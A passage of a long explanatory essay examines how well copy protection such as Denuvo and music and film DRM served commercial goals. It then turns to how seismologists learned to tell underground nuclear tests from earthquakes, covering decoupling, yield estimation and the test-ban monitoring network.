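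Designers can also reduce the amount of software that an attacker can exploit. Nintendo tried this on the Switch by removing the web browser, which hackers had used to get into earlier consoles. But it left a hidden browser for logging in to public Wi-Fi, and Roussel-Tarbouriech, Menard and colleagues (2019), in *Methodically Defeating Nintendo Switch Security*, describe how hackers got in through it. One team used a flaw that was already public from attacks on iPhones. Roussel-Tarbouriech and colleagues concluded that a company that reuses common software may also import its known weaknesses. Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor (2024), in *SoK*, a review of attacks on circuit boards, likewise found that programming errors and poor security design were the root causes of well-known attacks, including those that use chips added to consoles to run copied games.

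As manufacturers removed software errors, attackers turned to the hardware itself. *Hacking the Xbox 360 Hypervisor Part 2*, by the security engineer Ryan Miceli on I Code 4 Coffee, says that only one earlier software bug was known in the hypervisor, the small program that controls everything else on the console. Miceli found another in 2025, almost twenty years after the console's release. Long before that, hackers had bypassed the hypervisor by disturbing the processor's reset signal. *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (2021) cites that attack as an example of fault injection defeating otherwise very tight security. Its own case study is the Tegra X2, the successor to the Switch's chip. Temkin believed the X2 was free of the boot ROM error she had found in the earlier chip.

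## Where did digital rights management achieve its purpose?

A publisher who buys copy protection may hope to stop every copy, or only to protect revenue for long enough to justify the cost. Protection that is broken after three months has not stopped copying, but it may still have been worth buying if most people who will ever pay for the product do so in those three months. Judging commercial success therefore requires comparing how long the protection lasted with how quickly the product earns revenue.

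### The darknet predictions

In 2002 the Microsoft engineers Biddle and colleagues used the word "darknet" for all the ways people share copied files, from internet services to discs passed between friends. They assumed that some users would always manage to copy a popular work, that others would copy it from them if they wanted it, and that fast connections would link them all. Their main predictions have fared as follows:

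| Prediction | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Every popular work will leak | Nearly all have, though some games took years | Held |
| File sharing will remain efficient, at least for some users | It has, despite many lawsuits | Held |
| If courts close the public indexes of files, people will share within groups of friends instead | Courts closed Napster and Grokster, but other public indexes replaced them | Never tested |
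| A law requiring devices to detect hidden marks in copied files would fail | Congress never passed the bill that would have required this | Never tested |
| Sellers will probably earn more by leaving DRM off | Music download sales rose without it, but PC games lost revenue once hackers had broken it | Held for music, doubtful for games |

Biddle and colleagues also explained why the same protection can be useless in one market and valuable in another. If a copy instantly reached everybody who wanted it, even sophisticated DRM would achieve nothing, because a single leak would supply them all. Weak DRM would work well if people shared only within small, isolated groups. Real networks fall between these extremes, so the value of protection depends partly on how quickly and easily copies spread. The engineers wanted somebody to measure this but had no figures themselves.

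### What is a delay worth?

The best figures are for Denuvo, software that publishers add to PC games to stop people from removing the check that a player has bought the game. William Volckmann, a research associate at the University of North Carolina, studied it in *Revenue effects of Denuvo digital rights management on PC video games*, in the journal *Entertainment Computing*. KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release* describes his sample as 86 games with Denuvo, released on the online shop Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022.

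Most games sell best at launch, and their sales then decline. Comparing a game's sales before and after a crack would therefore count this normal decline as a loss to piracy. Volckmann needed to estimate what the game would have earned in the same weeks if nobody had cracked it. TweakTown quotes him as exploiting "the randomness with which Denuvo is cracked". If hackers crack one game in its third week while a similar game remains uncracked, and luck explains most of the difference in timing, the uncracked game's revenue shows roughly what the other would have earned.

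According to Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy*, he found that a crack in the first week cost a game about 20% of its revenue and a crack after six weeks about 5%. heise online's *Games* reports that a crack after twelve weeks made practically no difference. Slashdot gives the average loss as 19%, while heise online gives a mean of 15% and a median of 20% over the first twelve weeks.

A simple calculation shows why the date matters so much:

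loss = fraction of later sales that piracy takes × fraction of revenue still to come

If piracy takes a fifth of all sales after a game is cracked, a crack on release day costs 20% of revenue. A crack after the game has earned three quarters of its revenue costs only 5%, which is 20% of the remaining 25%. On Volckmann's figures, the first six weeks of protection save about 15% of a game's revenue, and the next six weeks save about another 5%.

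The study's weakest part is its sales data. Publishers rarely release weekly figures, so Volckmann estimated sales from the number of Steam reviews and players. Reviews are a reasonable choice, because Steam accepts them only from people who have the game in their accounts. But the share of buyers who write reviews may change as a game ages. Player counts include people who bought the game weeks earlier, and neither measure captures discounts or sales in other shops.

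The timing of cracks may also be less random than he assumed. The comparison would understate the loss if hackers attack the most popular games first, because those games would have sold better than the uncracked ones anyway, and overstate it if hackers break badly made games sooner.

The revenue lost to a crack also differs from what Denuvo earns a publisher. Every game in the sample had Denuvo, so the study could not count customers who refused to buy a game because of it. Publishers also pay for the software. Volckmann concluded that they could remove it after twelve weeks "with minimal losses" and might gain some customers who dislike DRM. InternetUA's *Система Denuvo тріщить по швах* (2026) says that publishers such as Square Enix often remove it after about six months to save on the fee.

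Despite these weaknesses, this is good evidence that a DRM system was commercially useful without stopping piracy. The usual argument for Denuvo, as the retailer Galaxus puts it, was that it kept pirates away for the first few weeks, when sales are highest. Between 2014 and 2022, that claim held for the games that were not cracked during those weeks.

### Denuvo since 2025

Those weeks have become much harder to rely on. At the end of 2025, pirates created a bypass that works from the most privileged level of a PC, according to VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026). It intercepts Denuvo's security checks and returns passing results, so nobody has to remove Denuvo from the game. Many bypasses of this kind use a hypervisor, which runs beneath the operating system and can feed false information to everything above it.

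Biddle and colleagues described this weakness in 2002. They wrote that tying a program to one computer works only if nobody can fake the computer's identity or easily alter the code that checks it. The hypervisor method attacks a check by giving it false information. Traditional cracks, which alter the code, also began to arrive sooner.

TechSpot reported that pirates bypassed *Resident Evil Requiem* and *Crimson Desert* within hours of release, and Galaxus reported that they bypassed *Pragmata* before it went on sale. Later in 2026, The FPS Review's *Denuvo Has Now Been Bypassed on Every Non-VR PC Game* cited a piracy community's list showing every Denuvo game as bypassed except those for virtual reality headsets. Meanwhile, a hacker known as voices38 was producing traditional cracks. InternetUA says that his crack of *Pragmata* took a month.

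A bypass on release day may do less damage than a first-week crack did in Volckmann's sample, because it is less attractive to use. According to TweakTown's *Hypervisor-based bypasses defeat Denuvo with day-zero cracks*, users must switch off an important Windows protection, which exposes them to malware and can make their computers slow or unstable. Cautious pirates may wait for an ordinary crack or buy the game instead. Volckmann's data ends in 2022, so it cannot show how many people make each choice.

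Denuvo's owner, Irdeto, said in March 2026 that it was working on a countermeasure. It may win back some time, as copy protection companies have done before. But Denuvo's earlier record no longer gave publishers who bought it in 2026 good reason to expect six weeks of protection.

### Music without locks

The record companies tried removing DRM. In April 2007 EMI became the first of the four major companies to drop it from its whole download catalogue. Barney Wragg, who was responsible for the decision, later said that DRM made music cumbersome to use and that no form of it had ever stopped flagrant piracy. Sony, Universal and Warner released part of their catalogues without DRM on Amazon that autumn, but kept it on Apple's much larger store until April 2009.

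Zhang (2014), in *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail*, used this gap of two years to measure the effect on sales. She collected monthly figures for 5,864 albums by 634 artists and compared the change in EMI's sales with the change at the other companies:

effect = (EMI after − EMI before) − (others after − others before)

Before EMI dropped DRM, its albums sold about 22% more online than the others in the sample. Afterwards they sold about 32% more, so the change raised its online sales by roughly 10%. Comparing the two gaps removes anything that affected all four companies equally, such as the general growth of downloads. Zhang's more detailed model, which also allows for each album's age and CD sales, gives the same figure. Wragg told her that EMI had also seen a rise of about 10%.

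The gain came almost entirely from obscure albums. Sales rose 30% for albums that had sold fewer than 25,000 copies in their first three years. Zhang thought people discovered this music when friends shared it. To check, she looked at artists who had also recorded for other companies and found that their less popular albums there also sold better, even though those albums still had DRM. This supports her explanation, since those albums had not become any easier to use.

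The result for hits is much less certain. For albums that had sold over a million copies, Zhang's 95% confidence interval runs from a fall in sales of about 32% to a rise of about 23%. Hits made up more than two thirds of sales in her sample, so a record company could not conclude from this result that sharing was harmless to its most valuable products. She also did not measure piracy directly, and it may have risen faster than sales.

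Music was also unusually easy to sell without DRM. The companies were already selling the same songs on CDs that anyone could copy to a computer, so protection on downloads was never likely to keep a song off file-sharing networks. American music sales fell from $14.6 billion in 1999 to $7.7 billion in 2009, by the industry's own figures, despite DRM on downloads. The engineers' advice to compete with pirates on convenience and price was therefore sound for music, but that does not mean a new PC game, which has no unprotected edition, would do equally well without protection.

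DRM came back to music when the industry moved to subscriptions. Spotify launched in 2008, and streaming now provides most of the industry's revenue. Subscribers can save songs to their phones, but the files are encrypted and stop playing when the subscription ends. Without a restriction like this, a customer could pay for one month, save thousands of songs and leave. DRM can enforce these rental terms without keeping the songs off pirate sites.

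### Why do studios still license leaked films?

Something similar happened with films, except that the studios never gave up DRM. In 2002 Biddle and colleagues thought that only very determined people would download a pirated film when they could rent one for a few dollars. Faster connections soon made downloading easy. Popular films and series now reach pirate sites quickly, often on the day a streaming service releases them, even though the service encrypts them.

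Studios continue to license their films to streaming services because a leak does not destroy the business. Subscribers pay for a large catalogue that plays easily on their televisions, and one pirated film is a poor substitute for that. DRM still stops ordinary customers from keeping everything they watch. Services can also reserve their highest picture quality for devices that decrypt video in protected hardware, which gives device makers a reason to accept the studios' conditions.

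Nobody knows how much revenue this protects. All the large services use DRM, so the comparison that Zhang made for music isn't possible here. The studios' willingness to keep licensing proves that they can tolerate the present amount of leakage, but not that DRM is what keeps it tolerable.

### Consoles and the servers behind them

Console makers had an advantage over DVD makers because they controlled the servers that players needed for online games, even though players controlled the consoles themselves. In November 2009 Microsoft banned a large number of modified Xbox 360s from its online service. Their owners could still play copied games alone but could no longer play against other people.

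The threat of a ban from online play raises the expected cost of piracy. Microsoft's designers wanted an attack on the Xbox One to cost about as much as ten games, or $600. Suppose a pirate would also lose $400 worth of online play if Microsoft caught him, and that he has an even chance of being caught. The expected loss of $200 raises his total expected cost to $800, so he must copy more than thirteen games to come out ahead. The ban works even if the console's own protection has failed completely, provided the server can detect a modified machine.

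Bans do little against someone who never goes online. Regular online checks can affect some of these people. In 2026, for example, VGC reported that PlayStation had apparently added a 30-day check to newly bought digital games. But such checks also inconvenience honest customers who have no connection, and an attacker with full control of a console may be able to fake them.

Hobbyists and pirates also had less reason to attack the Xbox One, because it allowed home-made programs and many of its games ran on PCs. This probably helps explain why its protection lasted so long, but nobody can say how much, because its hardware was also much harder to attack than that of Microsoft's earlier consoles.

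### How much credit does the technology deserve?

Volckmann's and Zhang's studies help separate the effects of technology from those of law. The same laws covered cracked and uncracked games, and copying an EMI song remained illegal after EMI removed the copy protection. So Denuvo saved revenue through its technology rather than through the law, and copy protection was not what persuaded people to buy EMI's music.

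Volckmann also found that even games cracked in their first week earned about 80% of what they would otherwise have earned. Those buyers paid although they could have had a free copy. Some were honest, some feared malicious software, and some wanted the automatic updates and online play that came with a purchase. Price and convenience therefore explain more of total sales than Denuvo does, though the other 20% still matters to publishers.

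The law is harder to assess. The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 forbids bypassing a lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, or distributing tools for doing so. Anyone harmed can sue. This allowed Denuvo, which owns no games, to sue voices38 in September 2026 over cracks for 26 games, as Van der Sar reports in *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker 'voices38' for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM*.

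The company still did not know who voices38 was in late November. The court had let it demand information from three online services. Discord had only the record of a deleted user, Reddit refused to hand over anything, and Valve, which runs Steam, supplied details of seven accounts that pointed to several countries. One of those accounts disappeared on the day the court approved the demands. Meanwhile, voices38 kept releasing cracks, according to Van der Sar in *Denuvo Fails to Unmask Game Cracker 'voices38', Eyes Private Tracker and Crypto*.

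The lawsuit may still have frightened other people. TweakTown's *Piracy group behind hypervisor-based Denuvo bypasses disbands following Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38* (2026) reports that a group known for hypervisor bypasses shut down that same month, after a member cited legal action as a concern. It is unclear whether its members stopped or continued under other names, and its existing bypasses remained.

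The law has been much more effective against businesses that can be found and sued. Copyright holders closed the early music websites by writing to the universities and companies that hosted them. Napster kept a central index of its users' files, so a court could order it to block songs, and users left as the selection shrank. In August 2009, ten years after hackers broke the encryption on DVDs, an American judge stopped RealNetworks from selling RealDVD, a program that copied films to a computer's hard disk. Anyone could find a free program that did the same job, but no large company could sell one in a shop or build one into a DVD player.

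Copy protection can therefore have legal value even after it has been broken. A manufacturer who wants to make a legitimate player must accept the studios' conditions to get a licence for the keys. What companies may sell affects ordinary customers more than what a skilled hacker can do. This control over products is probably the law's largest contribution, although it is also what critics of DRM dislike most.

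### The case that DRM failed anyway

Critics can point out that the industry originally wanted DRM to stop copying, not just delay it for a few weeks. By that standard, DRM failed for music, films and nearly all PC games.

They also argue that DRM mostly restricts paying customers. A pirate gets an unlocked copy, while the buyer may not be able to make a backup, lend the work to a friend or use it on another company's device. Zhang notes that customers can lose their purchases when a service closes. Biddle and colleagues argued that a protected song is worth less to the buyer than the free copy it competes with, so stronger protection can drive customers away.

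The evidence for such losses in games is suggestive but not strong. A study from the Rotterdam School of Management suggested that players rate games with Denuvo worse than games without it, according to RSM's *Studie*. Outlook Respawn reports tests by players in which a cracked copy of a game ran more smoothly than the version on sale. Angry reviews do not necessarily mean lost sales, and players who dislike Denuvo are not neutral testers. But Volckmann's comparison leaves out any such losses, so the 15% gain from six weeks of protection does not account for them.

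The critics of digital rights management have a strong argument in music, where the sellers removed the copy protection themselves and sold more. Their argument is weakest for game consoles, since Microsoft sold the Xbox One for years without any known piracy on it, and its customers accepted the restrictions as part of buying a console.

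## Could seismologists tell a nuclear test from an earthquake?

Scientists who argued over a nuclear test ban had to find out what had happened underground in a country they might not be allowed to enter, whereas designers of copy protection had to stop customers from using their own machines as they liked. From the Geneva experts' conference of 1958 onwards, the scientists disagreed about how many earthquakes would look like explosions and how much a country could muffle a secret test. After 1974 the American and Soviet governments also disagreed about how to estimate an explosion's yield from its seismic magnitude. Seismologists had answered most of these questions by the time governments signed the CTBT in 1996.

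### How seismic monitoring works

Monitoring an underground test takes four steps:

1. Detect the event. Seismometers also pick up wind, ocean waves and traffic, so analysts look for signals that stand out from this noise. They then work out which signals at different stations came from the same event.
2. Locate it, by finding the place, depth and time that best fit the arrival times at several stations.
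3. Identify it as an earthquake, an explosion or something else, such as a collapsing mine.
4. Estimate the yield, if it was a nuclear explosion.

Matching seismic signals to the events that caused them can be difficult. After the Rainier test of 1957, the US Atomic Energy Commission announced that nobody had detected it more than 400 km away. Scientists protested, and the Commission raised the distance to 3,700 km because of a recording in Alaska. But Richards and Zavales point out that the Alaskan recording contains many signals of similar size within 24 hours. An analyst who did not already know the time of the test would have struggled to pick out its signal.

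Seismologists can identify most earthquakes by location and depth. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a report for the US Congress, over 90% of seismic events in the Soviet Union were too deep or in an implausible place for a nuclear test. For the rest, seismologists rely on differences in how explosions and earthquakes move rock.

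An explosion pushes outwards about equally in every direction, so it produces strong P-waves, which squeeze and stretch the rock and arrive first. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other. This produces strong S-waves, which shake the rock from side to side, and strong surface waves, which travel along the ground.

The Geneva experts used only the first movement of the P-wave. An explosion should push the ground up at every distant station, while an earthquake should pull it down at some of them. The theory is correct, but the first movement is often so faint that noise hides it, so the method proved very unreliable.

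Comparing surface waves with body waves worked much better. In June 1963 Brune and two colleagues published a study of more than 100 earthquakes and 35 explosions. Among events with equally strong short-period waves, most earthquakes had surface waves 5 to 10 times larger than the largest from any explosion. The difference was even greater for an American test in the Aleutian Islands, which had a surface-wave magnitude of 3.9. An earthquake with the same body-wave magnitude would have had a surface-wave magnitude of about 6.1. Because magnitudes are logarithmic, that means surface waves about 160 times larger.

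Sykes and two colleagues later applied these methods to events of mb 4.5 and above around the world. They could identify 90% of the events as earthquakes by their depth or their location well out at sea, and they identified all the others by comparing waves. Richards and Zavales conclude that the wave-comparison method came too late to affect the talks that ended in 1963.

For the last step, seismologists fit a formula to explosions of known yield. A standard one, with Y in kilotons and logarithms to base 10, is:

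mb = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

The National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002) takes these constants from a 1992 study of tests at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, the main Soviet test site. The formula applies to tamped explosions, in which rock tightly surrounds the bomb. The multiplier is less than 1 because testers bury larger bombs deeper, where less of their energy becomes seismic waves.

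The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) also uses this formula for northern India and Lop Nor in China, but replaces 4.45 with 4.05 for Nevada, where the rock carries P-waves poorly. A five-kiloton test therefore has a magnitude of about 5.0 in Kazakhstan and 4.6 in Nevada. The multiplier of 0.75 fits tests above about one kiloton. For events below mb 4, the Council uses 1.0 instead, because testers are unlikely to bury such a small bomb as deeply as the usual formula assumes.

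### How many earthquakes would look like tests?

The Geneva experts estimated that each year 20 to 100 earthquakes on the continents could not be told apart from a five-kiloton explosion, and that inspectors would have to visit the sites. In October 1958 the United States carried out the Hardtack II tests. Only two of the eight underground explosions, Logan (5 kilotons) and Blanca (19 kilotons), produced enough seismic data to be useful. In January 1959 American negotiators told the Soviet delegation that the planned network would identify 90% of events only at about 20 kilotons, not at five.

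Carl Romney, a seismologist with the US Air Force, then told Congress that the number of confusing earthquakes was probably 700 to 3,000 a year, including 100 to 500 in the Soviet Union and China. By the early 1970s seismologists knew that the number in those two countries was about zero. Richards and Zavales trace the mistake to several separate estimates:

| Quantity | Romney's figure | Later figure |
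|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or more | 20,000 | 7,500 |
| Smallest event that a dense world network could reliably detect | Magnitude 4 to 4.5 | Magnitude 3 to 3.5 |
| Yield of a test of magnitude 4.75 | 19 kilotons | 10 kilotons in Nevada, 2.5 in Kazakhstan |

All these errors made a test ban look harder to verify.

Soviet scientists challenged the Hardtack data at a technical meeting in late 1959. Some of their objections were weak, such as the complaint that the Americans had used a different seismometer from the one the Geneva experts had specified. But they also objected to the American team's use of stations in the "shadow zone", about 1,000 to 2,000 km from an explosion, where a layer of rock deep below the surface spreads out and weakens the seismic waves. Including these stations in the averages lowered the magnitudes of Logan and Blanca and so raised the estimated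 number of false alarms.

Better records reduced the problem even before the 1963 treaty. American estimates of the number of shallow Soviet earthquakes had relied on records from 1932 and 1936. With newer data, the estimate fell from 100 a year to about 40 for magnitude 4.75 and above, and from 600 to 170 for magnitude 4.0 and above.

The dispute also led the US government to fund much of the research that settled it. In March 1959 a panel led by the physicist Lloyd Berkner recommended spending about $18 million a year on improving seismology, which had been receiving about $0.7 million a year from the government. The government provided the money and spent part of it on a worldwide network of about 125 standardized seismic stations.

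### Could a cheat muffle the explosion?

At Edward Teller's request, the physicist Albert Latter calculated how well a country could hide a test in a large underground cavity. An explosion packed tightly in rock crushes and melts the rock around it and sends out strong seismic waves. In a big enough cavity, the pressure spreads over a much larger wall. If the pressure stays below the rock's elastic limit, the wall springs back undamaged, and most of the energy goes into heating and compressing the gas inside.

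Latter calculated that decoupling could make the seismic signal about 300 times smaller. He and Hans Bethe, a physicist who supported a test ban, presented the theory to the Soviet delegation in 1959. Bethe recalled that the Russians "seemed stunned." They eventually accepted the theory but said nobody had shown it could work in practice.

The first large American trials, called Cowboy, used up to 2,000 pounds of chemical explosives in two round cavities in salt. Latter (1960), in *Concealment of Underground Explosions*, reported that the larger cavity reduced the signal by a factor of about 120 compared with a tamped explosion in salt. He still considered a factor of 300 the best estimate for the treaty, because that figure compared a cavity in salt with a tamped explosion in tuff, the soft volcanic rock of the Nevada test site. He believed tuff produced signals two or three times stronger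 than salt did.

In December 1961, Gnome, a three-kiloton tamped explosion in salt, produced stronger signals than the five-kiloton Logan test had in tuff. This undermined Latter's reason for raising 120 to 300. The 120 was also too high. Chemical explosives work less efficiently in a large cavity than when rock surrounds them, and correcting for this reduces the Cowboy result to about 70, according to the Office of Technology Assessment.

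In 1960, Teller and Latter told Congress that putting a heat-absorbing material such as carbon in the cavity could raise the reduction to a factor of 2,000. According to Sykes, very small nuclear explosions in Nevada showed that this did not work.

Only three nuclear tests provide much direct evidence about decoupling:

| Test | Yield | Cavity | Reduction in signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sterling, United States, 1966 | 0.38 kilotons | In salt, left by a 5.3-kiloton explosion | About 70 times |
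| Azgir, Soviet Union, 1976 | 8 to 10 kilotons | In salt, left by a 64-kiloton explosion | About 15 times |
| Mill Yard, United States, 1985 | 0.02 kilotons | In tuff | About 70 times |

The Azgir bomb was about three times too powerful for its cavity, so the explosion was only partly decoupled. It had a magnitude of about 4.1, and stations as far away as Canada recorded it.

Suppose a country sets off five kilotons in hard rock and achieves the full reduction of 70:

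- Tamped: 4.45 + 0.75 × log 5 = 4.97
- Effect of the cavity: log 70 = 1.85
- Decoupled: 4.97 − 1.85 = 3.12

The muffled test looks like a tamped explosion of about 50 tons. According to the National Academy of Sciences, about 60,000 earthquakes a year have a magnitude of 3 or more, and just over 7,000 have a magnitude of 4 or more, so a country that cheats by testing in a cavity can hide the explosion among many more earthquakes. A 300-fold reduction would have lowered the magnitude to 2.5, and a 2,000-fold reduction would have lowered it to 1.7.

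A cheating country would first have to build the cavity. The Office of Technology Assessment calculated that fully decoupling a five-kiloton explosion in salt would take a sphere at least 43 metres in radius, about 820 metres underground. A sphere that size has a volume of about 330,000 cubic metres. The usual way to hollow out salt is to dissolve it, which Sykes says takes about seven times the cavity's volume in water, or some 2.3 million cubic metres here. The country would then have to dispose of the brine without anyone noticing. A shallower cavity would have to be larger to contain the explosion, and an empty one much deeper than a kilometre would slowly close up.

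The United States found even a small cavity difficult to build. In 1962 it planned one for a 100-ton test, expecting the work to take a year and cost $3.2 million. By 1965 it had spent more than that and had not started digging.

Muffling also works less well against high-frequency waves. In the Sterling test, it reduced the waves by a factor of about 70 at low frequencies, but only about 7 at 20 vibrations a second. Seismic stations close to a test can record these faster vibrations, so stations inside the cheating country are more likely to detect a muffled test than stations outside it.

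High frequencies also helped counter another proposed trick, hiding a test by setting off the bomb just after an earthquake. A Norwegian station once recorded a Soviet test of about half a kiloton about a minute after a large earthquake in the eastern Soviet Union. The explosion is invisible in the ordinary recording but clear once a filter removes the lower-frequency waves.

### Why the 1963 treaty left out underground tests

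On 13 April 1959, two weeks after the date on Latter's first report, President Eisenhower proposed banning only tests in the ocean and in the atmosphere up to 50 km. *The Case for U.S. Ratification of the CTBT* (2009) says that Latter's "tentative findings" led Eisenhower towards a ban that excluded underground tests. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, rejected the proposal.

In February 1960 the United States offered to ban underground tests above magnitude 4.75 as well, and in March the Soviet Union accepted that limit. American experts thought it corresponded to about 20 kilotons. At the site in Kazakhstan where the Soviet Union later tested, the same magnitude would have meant only about 2.5 kilotons, so the Soviet Union had agreed to a much stricter limit than the Americans realised.

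The American and Soviet governments could not agree on how many inspections to allow. The United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some events that seismologists could not identify, and in 1961 it asked for 20 visits a year to the Soviet Union. The Soviet government, which saw inspections as a chance to spy, offered three. By early 1963 Kennedy wanted eight to ten, and Khrushchev would accept two or three.

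Romney's high estimate of the number of confusing earthquakes strengthened the case for many inspections. Decoupling was a different problem, because inspectors cannot visit the site of an explosion that nobody has detected. In March 1963 Romney told Congress that a cavity could weaken a signal by a factor of 200. Kennedy needed two thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty, and a comprehensive ban lacked enough support in Congress even if the two sides could agree on a number of inspections. American negotiators in Moscow tried once more for a comprehensive ban in July, but gave up after a few days. The treaty signed on 5 August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where both sides were confident their own instruments would detect violations.

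Sykes calls the decoupling claim a major factor in this result, and the timing of Eisenhower's proposal supports him. But there were other obstacles. The two sides had been arguing about inspections since 1958, before Latter did his calculations, and the American Joint Chiefs of Staff made an extensive programme of underground testing a condition of supporting even the limited treaty. Nobody can show that better estimates of decoupling would have produced a comprehensive ban.

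James Killian, Eisenhower's first science adviser, later called decoupling "a bizarre concept" contrived as part of a campaign against any test ban. He may have been right about Teller's motives, but the physical effect was real, and negotiators who ignored it would have left a gap in the treaty.

### Did the Soviet Union exceed 150 kilotons?

In 1974 the two countries signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. Monitors could easily detect and identify explosions of that size, so the argument moved to the last step, estimating the yield.

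American scientists had worked out the relation between magnitude and yield mainly from their own tests in Nevada. The rock deep beneath Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of the energy of P-waves. Kazakhstan lies on older, colder rock that transmits them well, so the same bomb produces a higher magnitude there. A Soviet test of 150 kilotons would have a magnitude of about 6.08, which the Nevada formula would convert to about 510 kilotons.

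American analysts knew about the difference and subtracted a correction, but for years the correction was too small. Several panels of seismologists recommended a larger one, and the government raised it more than once. A correction that was too small by only 0.1 of a magnitude unit would make a legal test of 150 kilotons look like one of about 200.

In March 1987 the Reagan administration reported that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. The Office of Technology Assessment disagreed. It found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 could have estimated yields above the 150-kiloton limit, depending on the method. The same methods put about as many American tests above the limit. Some estimates above the limit are unavoidable, because if a test's true yield is exactly 150 kilotons, random errors will make about half of the estimates too high. Statistical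 studies, including one by the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, concluded that the Soviet tests were consistent with the limit.

More seismic data could reduce the random errors but could not show how much the rock in Kazakhstan differed from the rock in Nevada. To learn that, American scientists needed to measure the yield of at least one Soviet explosion in some other way. In the Joint Verification Experiment of August and September 1988, each country let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site.

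The American method, CORRTEX, used an electrical cable in a hole beside the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable and short-circuited it, starting near the bomb and moving outwards. The speed at which the cable shortened gave the yield to within a factor of about 1.3. Seismic stations recorded the same explosion, so scientists could put its magnitude and its yield into the formula and solve for the constant that describes the site:

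constant = mb − 0.75 log Y

The National Academy of Sciences says that cooperation under the treaty gave both countries a shared understanding of how magnitude related to yield at their test sites, and that Russian documents released later supported these results. The treaty came into force in December 1990, with new rules that allowed measurements at the test sites.

### Who was right?

| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
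|---|---|---|
| About 170 control posts could identify 90% of events at five kilotons (Geneva experts, 1958) | Never tested | Nobody built the network |
| Hundreds of earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would look like five-kiloton tests (Romney, 1959) | Failed | The number was about zero |
| Each country's own instruments are enough to monitor any test ban (Soviet Union, 1962) | Failed | They could not reliably identify small, muffled tests |
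| A large cavity greatly weakens the signal (Latter, 1959) | Held | Sterling and Mill Yard confirmed it |
| The reduction is 300 times, or 2,000 with carbon (Latter and Teller, 1959 and 1960) | Failed | The measured figure is about 70 |
| A 20-kiloton test could escape the Geneva network in a cavity suited to one or two kilotons (Latter, 1960) | Never tested | The Azgir test suggests that it was wrong |
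| The Soviet Union had probably broken the 150-kiloton limit (Reagan administration, 1987) | Failed | The estimates were consistent with compliance |

The Geneva experts' network would probably have done better than they promised. Richards and Zavales estimate that it could have monitored the world down to magnitude mb 3. But the experts were right partly by luck, because the method they had planned to use to identify explosions turned out not to work, and seismologists later found a better one.

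If Latter was right about the 20-kiloton test, a country could have cheated using cavities that already existed. By the Kazakhstan formula, a tamped 20-kiloton test has a magnitude of about 5.4. A 15-fold reduction in the signal, as at Azgir, would lower this to about 4.25, well above the smallest magnitude the Geneva network could probably have detected. Latter's bomb would also have overloaded its cavity much more than the Azgir bomb did, so the reduction would probably have been smaller.

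Supporters of a ban also made mistakes about decoupling. In 1959, Berkner's panel thought that exploding a bomb in a cavity could probably make the test look only ten times smaller, an estimate that was too low by a factor of about seven.

At the 1960 hearings Teller said he had a hunch that future progress would favour concealment, while Bethe thought the next advances ought to come in detection. Bethe was right for tests above 10 kilotons. By 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment judged that no method of hiding a test that large was credible. It reported that most experts thought a good network of stations inside the Soviet Union could monitor a limit of around five kilotons, if the treaty also strictly limited opportunities to muffle tests by decoupling and set rules for chemical explosions. Experts' estimates of the smallest yield that anyone could reliably monitor ranged from one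 kiloton to ten. Below one or two kilotons, the Office found no convincing evidence that anyone could confidently tell a muffled test from a small earthquake or a mining blast. The 1996 treaty bans nuclear explosions of every size, including ones this small.

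## Has the test ban's monitoring network performed as promised?

When the US Senate debated the 1996 treaty in October 1999, the International Monitoring System (IMS) had almost no track record, so both sides argued from forecasts. On 6 October two American scientific societies issued a joint statement, which appears in the American Geophysical Union's *AGU and SSA to announce position statement on monitoring compliance* (1999). The societies expected the network, if governments built it as planned, to detect all seismic events of about magnitude 4 or larger, which they equated with about one kiloton. They also expected it to locate each event within 1,000 square kilometres, the largest area the treaty lets inspectors search.

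Two days later Trent Lott, the Republican leader of the Senate, argued that setting off a bomb in a large cavity could make its seismic signal 70 times weaker. A 70-kiloton test would then look like a one-kiloton test, which he said the network could not detect. Senator Jesse Helms made a similar claim about 60 kilotons, and added that North Korea, China and Russia could all carry out "significant testing without detection by our country". According to Sykes, nobody challenged these claims during the debate.

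The scientists and the senators thus disagreed about an undisguised one-kiloton explosion. Seven years later, North Korea set off one about half that size.

### Building the network

The full IMS will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives the number of stations that had passed their technical checks, known as certification, by the end of 2025:

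| Type of station | Planned | Certified | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | 50 | 45 | Ground motion, sent to Vienna continuously |
| Auxiliary seismic | 120 | 110 | Ground motion, sent when analysts ask for it |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | 11 | Sound travelling through the oceans |
| Infrasound | 60 | 54 | Sound too low for people to hear, mainly from explosions in the air |
| Radionuclide | 80 | 73 | Radioactive particles, and at 40 stations also radioactive gas |

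Many primary seismic stations are arrays, groups of sensors spread over several square kilometres. A wave reaches each sensor at a slightly different time, which shows the direction it came from, and combining the recordings makes weak signals easier to detect. The radionuclide stations detect the only evidence that can prove from a distance that an explosion was nuclear. Xenon, one of the gases they detect, hardly reacts with anything, so it can escape through cracks in the rock while other radioactive material stays trapped.

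All this data goes to a centre in Vienna, where computers produce lists of events within hours and analysts then check them. The centre does not judge whether an event was a bomb test, because the treaty leaves that to member states. An old worry was that a suspected country's technicians might tamper with their own station. To guard against this, the National Research Council says, the stations have devices that detect intruders and digital checks that would reveal altered data.

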